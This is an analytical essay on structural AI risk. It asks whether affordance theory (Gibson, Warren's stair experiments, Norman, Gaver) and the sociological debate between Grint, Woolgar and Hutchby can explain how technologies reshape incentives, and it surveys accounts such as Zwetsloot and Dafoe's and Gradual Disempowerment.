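# Affordances and technological mediation as an explanation of AI's structural effects

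## What structural accounts of AI risk claim, and the step they leave unexplained

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that arises because the technology changes the environment and the incentives people act under. This kind of harm can occur without anyone misusing a system or any system malfunctioning. A company might cut its safety testing because its rivals have cut theirs, or a government might strike early in a crisis because it fears that new sensors can find its missiles. The idea entered AI policy discussions at the end of the 2010s and has since appeared in company safety reports and academic papers.

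Writers on structural risk say that AI "shapes incentives", but they seldom explain the steps by which a device or program would do that. Two older bodies of theory offer possible explanations. Affordance theory concerns what an object makes possible for a particular user, and mediation theory concerns how a technology alters what people perceive and value. Whether either can explain the missing steps depends on what the structural accounts claim.

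### Misuse, accident and structure

In the late 2010s, analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, for instance by faking a voice to defraud someone. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories direct attention to the last link in an often much longer causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at the situation in which people decide. Social scientists call this situation "structure" and contrast it with the "agency" of the people in it. Incentives, the differences in payoff between a person's options given what others do, are a large part of structure.

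Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first illustration of a structural cause is the role of Europe's railways in the First World War. On one prominent account, the railways helped to start the war and to widen it. Mobilisation in 1914 depended on interlocking train schedules, so governments had to decide fast and mobilise completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have pushed governments with largely defensive aims into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered. The case therefore illustrates what a structural cause would look like, but it is poor evidence that such causes are common.

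The perspectives also lead to different remedies. Someone worried about misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or access, and someone worried about accidents wants a more careful engineer. Both expect the danger to drop if one agent behaves differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would hardly reduce the danger. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They do not try to measure how often their assumption holds.

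This account raises two questions. The first is how AI affects structure. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helps a rival process sensor data and track submarines and missile launchers, that ability looks less secure, and even a defensively minded state has a reason to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war could happen without any autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They mention other effects more briefly, including monopoly if AI favours large firms, and loss of privacy if AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell.

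Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask how structure affects AI, using the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained.

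The example fits their claim about single agents less neatly than they suggest. One team could have prevented this death by leaving one brake enabled, but it could not have changed the pressure on everyone else testing such cars. The claim therefore has to be about how often such crashes happen, and a single crash cannot settle that.

### What later authors made of the idea

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian 2024, latest version May 2025) sorts structural risks by whether social pressure or technology comes first. In "antecedent structural causes", social pressure precedes the dangerous system, as when a commercial race leads a developer to release a model before testing it properly. In "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and society shifts in response. Kilian's main example is the algorithm that selects what people see on social media. In "deleterious feedback loops",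 each affects the other. For example, China's programme to merge civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, which in turn sped up China's own chip-making.

Kilian admits that the scheme has a "chicken-and-egg problem", since each kind of cause sets off the others. The account also rests on three drivers (trust, power and incentives) that operate at every level from the individual to the globe. It therefore takes incentives as given and leaves unexplained how a technology changes them. Kilian describes measuring structural risk as difficult and imprecise, and proposes an index based on the spread of AI, its integration into business and defence, the state of AI policy, and people's dependence on AI. Such an index could show that AI is spreading, but not why people who encounter it choose differently.

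*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Dafoe, gives a more exact definition. It distinguishes structural risks from misuse, mistakes and misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend). It calls a harm structural if it arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. This turns the 2019 assumption about single agents into a criterion, which excludes the Uber crash because one safety control would have prevented it.

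Elsewhere in the same document, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that build up slowly enough to leave time, in principle, for countermeasures. Their examples include surveillance that keeps dictatorships in place and deniable attacks that upset a balance of power. These fit the description poorly, since somebody presumably intends the surveillance and the attacks. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope because each often needs its own remedy, and the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, likewise says that structural risks are "not a design target" of its risk list.

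Sources disagree about how much structural harm has already occurred. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, calls the structural risks of such agents mostly theoretical and not yet realised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers AI more broadly and refers to "systemic risks" from widespread deployment, says AI is already affecting labour markets and the information people rely on.

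*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a fuller account than any of these. It argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they cannot neglect them for long. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work instead, that need disappears, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Problems in one system spread to others, because economic power buys political influence and political decisions shape markets. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even though no AI has seized power.

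Kulveit and colleagues do say why firms would go along with it:

- Competitors that delegate decisions to AI will come to decide faster and better.
- A firm can copy software for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train.
- Labour law and payroll taxes apply to people and hardly at all to programs.
- Once people expect AI to take over a skill, fewer of them invest in learning it, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

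This comes closer to a mechanism than Kilian's drivers do. But each item is a claim that a difference in payoff exists or will exist, and none includes the size of that difference. The account also relies heavily on competition between firms, which is a rival explanation in its own right.

### Where the category ends

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, holds that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as climate change is. This claim about proportions requires structural risk to be a clearly bounded category, which is doubtful.

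*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) had already advised against asking what share of all danger is structural. It treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given danger. In a later comment under the post, Clarke replied to a reader who objected to calling the Uber crash an accident because the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Clarke went further than the post, arguing that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. Clarke added that one could name each case after the cause that "mostly" produced it, but that it is unclear what "mostly" means.

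Older disasters raise the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate accidents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to argue that organisations drift towards failure for structural reasons, and that AI developers face the same dynamics. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind document, counts the 737 MAX crashes as accidents because people do blame Boeing for them. The disagreement is mostly over which cause should determine how a case is classified, and less over what happened.

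This objection seems right when structural risk is treated as a category for sorting harms. It is weaker against the more modest claim that incentives are one cause among several and that technology can alter them. But anyone who makes that claim needs to explain how incentives work as a cause.

### Three tests for a mechanism

Some of the examples do contain such an account. In the railway example, a property of the technology, its interlocking schedules, closed off slow or partial mobilisation. The nuclear example runs from sensors to submarines to the fear of a first strike. Other examples give little explanation. Clarke and Whittlestone write that AI increases the benefit of building surveillance systems, but do not elaborate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment as "insufficiently sociologically specified".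 Jedlička argues that they lack social mechanisms, meaning recurrent causal processes through which people, institutions and shared meanings affect how a technology spreads and what results.

A proposed mechanism should meet three tests. First, it should specify which actions a technology makes easier or harder, for whom, and by how much. The amount matters because an incentive is a difference between payoffs. If one option is far better than another, making the worse one slightly easier won't change the choice. Even in their railway example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't indicate how much a day's delay would have harmed a government in 1914, which one would want to know before blaming the railways for the war.

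The second test is whether the mechanism leaves people choices. Jedlička borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. An explanation that makes adoption inevitable cannot account for places where people refused a technology, or adopted it and later gave it up. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues make this mistake by describing only feedback that makes matters worse and a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation, and give reasons why AI would weaken them. But they also write that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually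 lose their place to those who do not, which leaves people very little choice.

The third test concerns people who never use the technology. Structural risk is a claim about everyone's incentives, but most evidence about a technology concerns its users. A person's incentives can change because their own options become easier or harder, or because other people act differently and so change what the person would gain or lose from each option. Only the second kind of change can reach a non-user. An explanation therefore has to show what the technology newly allows users to do, what they actually do, and how their actions change everyone else's incentives. The missing step between one user's options and everyone's incentives is the aggregation gap.

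*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control over their own judgements and actions when they use AI models, assumes the step from individual to structural effects as a condition. If people working with AI produce work that departs from human values but still outcompete people working alone, then important economic and cultural work may drift away from those values. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Once much of a society's conversation and entertainment runs through AI systems, a person who abstains from using them loses company. This is the right kind of explanation, because other people's behaviour is what makes abstaining difficult. However, they do not estimate how many people would have to switch before this happened, and the nearest existing parallel they give is the need to hire a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

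## Affordances: what an environment offers an actor

An affordance is a possibility for action that an object or environment offers to a particular actor. A floor affords walking to a person, and the surface of a pond affords it to some insects. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun in the 1960s as part of a theory of perception, and designers, roboticists and sociologists later adopted it. The concept appeals to people asking how a device changes what people do because it refers to both the device and the person, and most of the arguments about it start from this dual reference.

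### Gibson's idea

*The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of Gibson's 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, starts with the ground, which supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but how large or rigid the surface must be depends on the animal's size and weight. A person can also sit on such a surface if it is knee-high, a height that differs between children and adults. Similarly, a hand can grasp an object whose opposite sides are closer together than the hand's span, so a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch cube, unless it has a handle.

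Gibson concluded that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like". The cube example makes this fairly clear. Whether a hand can grasp the ten-inch cube depends on both the cube's width and the hand's span, regardless of what anyone believes.

Gibson's more radical claim was that people perceive affordances directly. Most psychologists of the time assumed that a person first registers an object's shape, colour and size, then adds its meaning from memory or by inference. Gibson held that people normally notice first what they can do with a thing, and attend to its separate qualities only when they have a reason to, such as an experimenter's request. The layout of surfaces determines the structure of the light they reflect, and Gibson argued that this structure already contains the information about what the layout affords.

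The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that this leaves out most of what the perceiver contributes. The roboticists Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007) raise a related difficulty in their review *To afford or not to afford*. Someone who wants to sit down may look for anything that affords sitting, but it is unclear how affordances would help them recognise their own chair. An explanation of structural risk probably does not need direct perception. Even if people had to work out slowly and consciously what a new tool lets them do, the tool would still have changed their options.

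Gibson took part of the idea from the Gestalt psychologists, who had observed that people seem to see a thing's use as immediately as its colour. One of them, Kurt Koffka, held that a postbox has a "demand character", a kind of pull on the observer, but only for someone with a letter to post. Gibson argued instead that the postbox affords posting letters whether or not anyone wants to post one or is looking at it, although a need can draw attention to an affordance.

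An affordance therefore covers what would happen if a person acted, while an incentive also depends on how much the person wants it to happen. Two people can pass the same postbox and both be able to use it, though only one has a reason to. Gibson did include consequences in the concept of affordance. Some substances afford nutrition and others poisoning, and the brink of a cliff affords falling off. But these benefits and injuries are biological facts, which Gibson kept separate from pleasure and displeasure.

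Unlike the cube, the postbox also depends on a postal system for what it affords. Gibson wrote that it affords posting "to a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system". If the postal service closed, the box would no longer afford posting, even if nobody had touched it. Gibson thought that other people provide the richest affordances because they respond to what one does. What a buyer affords a seller, for example, is inseparable from what the seller affords the buyer. The chapter points towards the aggregation gap by listing economic and political behaviour among the things that depend on perceiving such affordances, but it does not work through an economic case or close the gap.

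Gibson proposed that an ecological niche is a set of affordances. Ecologists use "niche" to mean how an animal lives more than where it lives. Some niches may be empty, because the environment may offer things that no animal has yet used. People have cut, levelled and paved the earth to change what it affords them, making their own lives easier but life harder for most other animals. For example, building a motorway changes a deer's options even though the deer has no use for the road. Altering affordances for users can therefore also alter them for non-users, at least when both live in the same physical surroundings.

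### Warren's stairs

Gibson gave very few measurements. In *Perceiving affordances* (1984), the psychologist William Warren reported three stair-climbing experiments that varied step height relative to leg length.

In the first, short and tall participants looked at steps of different heights and judged which ones they could climb. *Perception of Affordance during Short-Term Exposure to Weightlessness in Parabolic Flight*, a later study that takes Warren's as its model case, adds that they had to judge whether they could climb "in a normal fashion", which presumably rules out using hands and knees. Tall participants accepted higher steps. Warren then found each group's critical height, which participants judged climbable half the time. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, the difference between the groups disappeared when Warren divided the critical height by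 leg length. The boundary for both groups was 0.88 of leg length.

Warren also had a biomechanical model that predicted where the boundary should be:

critical height = leg length + upper leg − lower leg

When a person stands on one straight leg, the hip is a leg's length above the floor. If the person raises the other thigh as far as it will go and lets the shin hang down, the knee is higher than the hip by the length of the upper leg, and the foot is at the greatest height the formula allows. For someone with a 75 cm leg, with 33 cm above the knee and 42 cm below it, that height is 75 + 33 − 42 = 66 cm, or 0.88 of the leg's length.

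In the other experiments, which concerned comfort, Warren measured the energy people used in climbing and found that the riser height they preferred by sight was close to the one that took the least energy, about a quarter of leg length. Şahin and colleagues call the two kinds of result critical points, where an action becomes possible or impossible, and optimal points, where it takes the least effort.

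The ratios are easy to apply to two invented people. *Climbability*, a short summary of the research, notes that Warren calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height.

| | Shorter person | Taller person |
|---|---|---|
| Standing height | 160 cm | 188 cm |
| Sitting height | 85 cm | 98 cm |
| Leg length | 75 cm | 90 cm |
| Highest climbable step (0.88 of leg length) | 66 cm | 79 cm |
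| Least tiring step (about 0.25 of leg length) | 19 cm | 23 cm |

The taller person can climb a 70 cm step because it is 0.78 of their leg length, but the shorter person cannot because it is 0.93 of theirs. Measuring the step and each person's legs is enough to predict who can climb it. This is about the best answer affordance research has to the requirement that a mechanism specify which actions become easier, for whom and by how much.

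The comfort ratio is probably more useful than the critical ratio for explaining incentives. New technologies sometimes make the impossible possible, but more often they make an already possible task cheaper or less tiring. The critical ratio doesn't help explain such cases, but Warren's energy measurements do, because they show how much energy it takes to climb steps of each height. Energy use is only part of a payoff, though, since someone may climb a very tiring staircase to reach something worth having.

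The evidence is also more limited than its fame suggests. In the first experiment, people's judgements of what they could climb matched the model's calculations, which is weaker evidence than a match with what they managed when they tried. The results do not establish direct perception either, because a person who had learned from years of using stairs to make a quick estimate would presumably give the same answers.

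Later researchers extended the method to other actions. The review *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* lists catching an object, crossing a ditch and passing under a barrier. In a more recent article, *Information Is Where You Find It*, Warren applies the same reasoning to gaps, which an animal can pass through only if they are wider than its body. Şahin and colleagues find that the experiments are numerous but not very diverse. Most of them divide one measurement of the environment by one measurement of the body and ask for a yes-or-no judgement, which the review calls a "crude simplification" that happened to be enough for the actions studied. In one exception, a 1996 study of people crossing a street, the critical quantity was a gap in time, and the walker's movement mattered as well as their build. It is hard to say what measurement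 would replace leg length for an action such as writing a persuasive letter.

### A property of the stairs, or of the stairs and the climber?

Warren's ratio divides the height of a step by the length of a leg, and psychologists still disagree about whether the affordance is a property of the environment, the actor or the relation between them. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a blog post that rereads Gibson's chapter, says people still argue about what affordances are because affordances are "slightly weird".

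Michael Turvey proposed in 1992 that an affordance is a disposition of the environment, meaning a potential that is realized when it meets its counterpart. Salt is soluble even in a dry jar, and it dissolves when it meets water, which has the matching power to dissolve it. Stairs likewise have a property that makes them climbable, and a person has a matching property, which Turvey called an effectivity.

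Turvey's formal definition takes two things, the stairs X with a property *p* and the person Z with a property *q*, and joins them into a system W:

W = j(X with *p*, Z with *q*)

Here j stands only for bringing the two together. Then *p* is an affordance of X, and *q* is the effectivity of Z, if and only if there is some third property *r* such that:

- W has *r*;
- W has neither *p* nor *q*;
- neither X nor Z has *r* alone.

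In this example, *r* is the climbing itself, which requires both a person and stairs. The affordance, however, is *p*, which belongs to the stairs.

Thomas Stoffregen objected in 2003 that this undermines direct perception. If the affordance belongs to the stairs alone, then someone who perceives it has learned something about the stairs and must still work out whether they suit their own legs, which is the extra step that Gibson wanted to remove. Stoffregen kept most of Turvey's notation but moved the affordance to W. The relation between the two properties, written *p*/*q*, yields a new property *h*, and *h* is an affordance of W if and only if W has *h* and neither X nor Z has it. For stairs, one can read *p*/*q* literally as Warren's ratio. The 0.78 in the example above describes the step and the taller person together, not either one alone.

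Anthony Chemero, also in 2003, defined affordances as relations between the abilities of organisms and features of the environment:

Affords-φ (feature, ability)

The symbol φ stands for the behaviour, so the stairs case becomes Affords-climbing (riser height, ability to climb). Unlike Stoffregen's, this definition includes the behaviour. It also improves on measurements of the body by replacing them with abilities, since two people with equally long legs may differ in how well their knees work. Abilities can also fail, which Chemero counted against treating affordances as dispositions. A disposition such as salt's solubility always shows itself in the right conditions, whereas people sometimes stumble on stairs they are able to climb.

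Chemero takes affordances to be normative relations, meaning that an action can go right or wrong. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* objects that this fits badly with the law-like connection between light and affordances that direct perception was supposed to depend on.

Şahin and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from writers changing viewpoint without saying so. They imagine a person watching a dog play with a ball, and distinguish the perspectives of the dog, the environment and the observer. This seems at least partly right, since all three definitions are compatible with the same prediction about who can climb a 70 cm step.

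The definitions differ in how they describe change. Suppose the shorter person puts on stilts. On Turvey's account, the stairs keep the same property, and only the person's effectivity is new. On the relational accounts, a new affordance has appeared, even though the stairs are the same. The relational description is handier for studying technology, because people often acquire skills or equipment that let them do new things with an unchanged device.

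### From perception to design

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, discussed affordances with Gibson in spring 1979 and disliked the theory. He nonetheless did more than almost anyone to popularize the term, through *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), a book about why people struggle with doors, taps and other ordinary objects. The book defines affordances as "the perceived and actual properties of the thing", above all those that determine how someone could use it.

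Gibson distinguished what an object affords from whether anyone perceives it. For him, a postbox that nobody has noticed still affords posting letters. Norman wanted to know how designers can make an object's use obvious, and for that purpose a function that users cannot detect is useless. Many designers therefore took "affordance" to mean whatever a user can see to do.

Another researcher in human-computer interaction, William Gaver, pulled the two apart again in a 1991 paper, *Technology Affordances*. Gaver asked separately whether an action is possible and whether there is perceptible information suggesting that it is. The answers give four cells, shown here with everyday examples:

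| | The action is possible | The action is not possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Information suggests the action** | Perceptible affordance: a mug with a handle that fits the hand | False affordance: a closed glass door that looks like an open doorway |
| **No information suggests the action** | Hidden affordance: a cupboard with no handle that opens when pressed | Correct rejection: a blank wall that nobody tries to walk through |

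The glass door is Gibson's own example. An adult who mistakes the glass for air walks into it, and Gibson remarked that a little dirt on the surface would have prevented the accident. He also described the reverse mistake, which occurred in the "visual cliff" experiments that Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk published in 1960. Researchers laid a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop, and many crawling infants patted the glass but would not venture onto it, although it would have held them. In Gaver's terms, the support was a hidden affordance. Gibson described both cases as misperceptions of affordances, which he held to be present or absent regardless of what anyone perceives, so Gaver's table mostly restores Gibson's distinction rather than revising it.

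Norman conceded the point in a 1999 article, where he separated real affordances from perceived ones and promised to use "perceived affordance" throughout a revised edition of the book. He also complained about graphic designers who claimed to have "added an affordance" to a screen when they had only drawn something that suggested an action. Norman regarded such drawings as symbolic communication, which works only for users who know the convention. For example, a person can click anywhere on a web page, but needs to have seen links before to know that clicking on blue underlined text will do something.

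In 2008 Norman proposed a different word, "signifier", for a perceptible cue from which a user learns what can be done and where, and used it in the book's 2013 edition. The flat metal plate on a door is a signifier for pushing. Whether pushing will work depends on the door's hinges and weight and the strength of the person in front of it. A signifier need not be deliberate, so the dirt on Gibson's glass door would count as one. This vocabulary is clearer than the one Norman started with, but the older usage has survived alongside it, and the mixture is one reason some critics find "affordance" too vague to explain anything.

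This distinction is useful in explaining incentives because people choose among the options they perceive, but the results depend on what is actually possible. A designer who adds a signifier can therefore change what many people do without changing what the device makes possible. A hidden affordance may have no effect for years and then change behaviour quickly once somebody discovers it and tells others, so the date a device appears is a poor guide to when its effects will begin. False affordances can also influence choices. A dummy security camera records nobody, but it may deter thieves as effectively as a working one until people learn that it is fake.

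## Do technologies have fixed properties? Hutchby against Grint and Woolgar

Warren could predict who would be able to climb a step because its height stays the same whoever looks at it. In the 1990s the British sociologists Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar denied that a machine's capacities can be treated as fixed in this way. In 2001 Ian Hutchby, also a British sociologist, used Gibson's concept of affordance to argue against them. The dispute matters for structural risk because anyone who traces a change in everyone's incentives to a technology assumes that the technology itself contributes something that stays the same from one user to the next.

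### Technology as text

Grint and Woolgar compared a technology to a text: designers write it, and its capacities depend on how users read it. Woolgar had earlier explored this metaphor in "Configuring the user", a chapter in Law's 1991 collection *A Sociology of Monsters*, where he admitted that machines are a hard case because their effects usually look obvious. In *The Machine at Work* (1997), Grint and Woolgar applied the idea to computer development, reproductive technologies and Russian roulette. Times Higher Education's review, *Ghouls in the machine*, called the book a powerful rebuttal of the belief that technologies have built-in effects.

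The idea is stronger than it first sounds. Buyers learn what a machine can do from brochures and salespeople, and engineers learn it from tests that people design and interpret. When two such accounts conflict, a sociologist cannot resolve the conflict by comparing both with the machine itself, because the sociologist's description would be a third account. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, the philosopher Philip Brey traces this reasoning to the sociology of knowledge, which tries to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Applied to technology, this approach rules out saying that a product succeeded because it worked better, since people at the time may have been arguing about whether it did.

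Brey counts Woolgar among the "strong" social constructivists, who attribute no properties or effects to technologies themselves. Milder constructivists do attribute effects to them, usually relative to a social context. Grint and Woolgar thought the milder version did not go far enough. In a 1995 article, they argued that most critics of technological determinism (the view that technology dictates how society changes) still assumed some fixed core in the technology, and that these critics' fear of "excessive" relativism was unfounded.

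Rob Kling, who studied computing in organisations, challenged Grint and Woolgar in a 1992 exchange in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, arguing that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with a dozen roses than with bullets. They replied in "Computers, Guns, and Roses: What's Social about Being Shot?" that even the claim that guns kill depends on interpretation. Someone has to establish that a person is dead and that the bullet was the cause, rather than, say, a heart attack or a botched operation, and then decide whether to attribute the death to the gun or to the person who fired it. Doctors, coroners and courts make these judgements, and they sometimes disagree.

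This shows that reports of an effect depend on interpretation, but not that the effect itself does, since the soldiers would fall before any coroner arrived. Kling also understood that interpretation matters. In *Reading "All About" Computerization*, Kling examined how authors' rhetorical strategies colour their claims about what computers do to society.

Strong constructivism also has difficulty explaining unintended consequences, which are the main concern of structural accounts. Brey observes that if all effects result from social choices, it is hard to see how any of them could be wholly unintended. The sociologist Wiebe Bijker answers that groups invest so much in the accepted version of a technology that nobody can easily change it, so it can affect them in ways that none of them fully controls. On this view, the technology is again close to fixed, but by people's investments rather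 than by its materials.

### The lead that did not fit

Both sides have interpreted the same small incident. Woolgar spent eighteen months as a project manager's assistant at a company that made computers for schools. In February 1989, in the sitting room of a terraced house near the factory, the company was testing whether novices could set up its new model with the draft manuals. Secrecy kept the testers from recruiting strangers, so they relied mostly on staff. They asked a woman called Ruth to connect a printer. Woolgar's chapter includes a transcript, which runs roughly as follows:

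1. Ruth switches the computer off, although the instructions don't tell her to, and looks through the booklets.
2. She takes the printer booklet round to the back of the machine, searches for about half a minute, and says she must be "extremely thick".
3. She asks a tester, Nina, for help. Ruth explains that she expected to find a similar connection on the machine but cannot see a free one.
4. Nina inspects the back of the computer, then crosses the room to look at an older model.
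5. Nina announces that the two models are incompatible. The testers had given Ruth a lead for the older one. Ruth is relieved, and Nina says it was the testers who were being silly.

Woolgar was interested in how the blame shifted from Ruth to the machine. Until Nina announced that the task was impossible, the failure could have been Ruth's or the machine's, and Ruth assumed it was hers. As an insider, Nina had the authority to call the task impossible, while Ruth, who had looked at the same socket, did not. On Woolgar's reading, the outcome determined in retrospect that the computer, not Ruth, had been the one being tested all along.

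In the same chapter, Woolgar narrowed the dispute by conceding that although any reading of a machine is possible in principle, in practice "only a limited set of readings is possible". He attributed the limits to how designers organise the machine and everything around it. Labels on the company's computers warned that opening the case would void the warranty, and others told users who were unsure to consult the manual or ring a hotline. Woolgar called this "configuring the user", by which he meant defining, enabling and constraining what the user does. *Reconfiguring the user*, a later study of software projects that involved users heavily, adds that users and employers configure the designers in turn. The missing socket was a different kind of limit, because nobody had intended it to guide Ruth and the testers did not know about it.

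### Hutchby's reply and Rappert's objection

Hutchby (2001), in *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*, argued that sociologists had focused so much on how society shapes technology that they neglected how technology shapes social life. Hutchby accepted that people interpret machines, but claimed that a machine's affordances limit how people can interpret it. A socket affords inserting a connector of matching shape, and Ruth knew this from years of plugging things in. She failed because the connector and the socket were technically incompatible.

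Hutchby complained that Grint and Woolgar never say whether Ruth tried the lead or simply saw no socket that looked right. In the 1991 transcript, Ruth says she was looking for a similar connection and could not see a free one, which largely answers the question. This favours Hutchby, because Ruth had seen the mismatch before any insider declared it, although she didn't trust what she saw.

If Nina had insisted that the task was possible, Ruth might have searched for another ten minutes and felt worse, but the printer would still have been unconnected. If the lead had fitted, she would probably have plugged it in, and nobody would have needed to decide who was at fault. So the shapes explain why no connection was made, while Nina's authority explains why Ruth first doubted herself and later stopped. The two accounts mostly answer different questions, and Grint and Woolgar are wrong only if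 they think theirs answers both.

Brian Rappert, another sociologist, objected in 2003 that researchers should investigate affordances rather than invoke them as explanations. Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis adopt this position in their working paper *When is an Affordance?* (2009). One reason to take it seriously is that explanations based on affordances can be circular. If a researcher learns what a machine affords by watching what people manage to do with it, then saying "they did it because the machine afforded it" adds nothing.

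Hutchby (2003), in *Affordances and the analysis of technologically mediated interaction*, answered that the concept of affordances corrects a habit of giving priority to how people represent technologies. It may do so, but the circularity remains. A better answer is that one can measure a connector and a socket before anybody tries to join them, as Warren measured legs and steps. Where no independent measurement is available, as with writing a persuasive letter, Rappert's warning still applies.

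### Filters, plugs and helpers

The published version of the working paper, *Bodies, Technologies and Action Possibilities* (Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis, 2010), agrees with Hutchby that the missing socket is necessary to explain what Ruth did. But it is not sufficient, because Ruth kept looking after people who knew more than she did had assured her that the connection existed. The rules of the trial also seem to have kept her from looking for another lead or changing the plug, as she might have done at home.

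Bloomfield and colleagues compare Ruth with the astronauts of Apollo 13, who in 1970 had to abandon their damaged command module and travel home in the lunar module. The filters that removed carbon dioxide from the lunar module's air lasted about 40 person-hours, or 13 hours for a crew of three. The command module had spare filters, but they were square and the lunar module's sockets were round. Engineers on the ground built an adapter from suit hoses, cardboard manual covers, plastic bags and duct tape, all of which the crew also had on board. They radioed instructions to the crew, who built a working copy.

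Ruth and the astronauts faced much the same physical problem, a part that did not fit, but the outcomes were opposite. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that possibilities for action emerge from relations among several people and objects. They borrow the term "cascades" of affordances from the sociologist Mike Michael. In his example, socks make boots easier to wear, boots hold crampons, and crampons make a snowy slope climbable for the person wearing them.

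The Apollo case also supports Hutchby more than Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. The engineers had a great deal of authority, but they could not make a square filter fit just by saying that it did, so they had to use hoses and tape.

For her fieldwork, Yvonne Latham took part in a charitable scheme in north-west England that gave reconditioned computers to housebound disabled people. One of them, "Jim", was in his early sixties, had cerebral palsy and used a wheelchair. His computer, from an industrial donor, had a plug with a horizontal earth pin that would not fit a domestic socket. The scheme's coordinator replaced the plug in Jim's kitchen, using a knife where the screwdriver was too big and worrying aloud about safety rules. The kitchen unit was the only surface Jim could reach.

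Nine months later, Jim had a shelf at the right height for his wheelchair. He could not see the keys from there, so his support worker had propped up the keyboard with a wedge of wood and Blu-Tack. Jim had also surprised his support worker and Latham by learning to use an ordinary mouse, and had sent back the special one ordered for him. The scheme was meant to get him online, but he was still offline because his support worker feared he might open unsuitable websites.

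Other participants had different arrangements:

- Linda, who had multiple sclerosis, had been typing on her computer until she received a new wheelchair without a tray for the keyboard. Her broadband equipment sat behind an armchair because her volunteer had left.
- Kathryn, who also had multiple sclerosis, refused a volunteer because she did not want anyone to see her having a spasm. Her son used the computer for her.
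- Ron, who was quadriplegic, had voice-recognition software, but somebody had to switch on the computer and put the headset on him.

Linda's case is the most telling because her computer had not changed. With a different wheelchair, she could no longer do what she had been able to do with the computer.

From such cases Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that people and objects achieve affordances together, and that objects do not simply possess them. The dispute is partly about words, since some of the psychologists who defined affordances as relations had already denied that they belong to the object alone. But properties such as the shape of a plug do belong to the object, and the coordinator in Jim's kitchen took that for granted when he reached for the screwdriver. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that such improvisation relies on material constraints.

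The more substantial finding is how much help participants needed to use their computers. The scheme supplied equipment and helpers to people who needed both, so the study probably exaggerates how much help most computer users need. But it also reveals arrangements that other users overlook, such as a desk of the right height. The study describes only four participants by name, which is enough to show that the same kind of machine can have different results, but not how often this happens.

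### The same technology in many settings

A claim that a technology has the same effect everywhere is therefore incomplete without an account of what else has to be in place. Uniform effects depend on uniform settings as well as on the device. Sometimes these conditions are easily met. A domestic plug, for example, works in almost any British kitchen because the country standardised its sockets.

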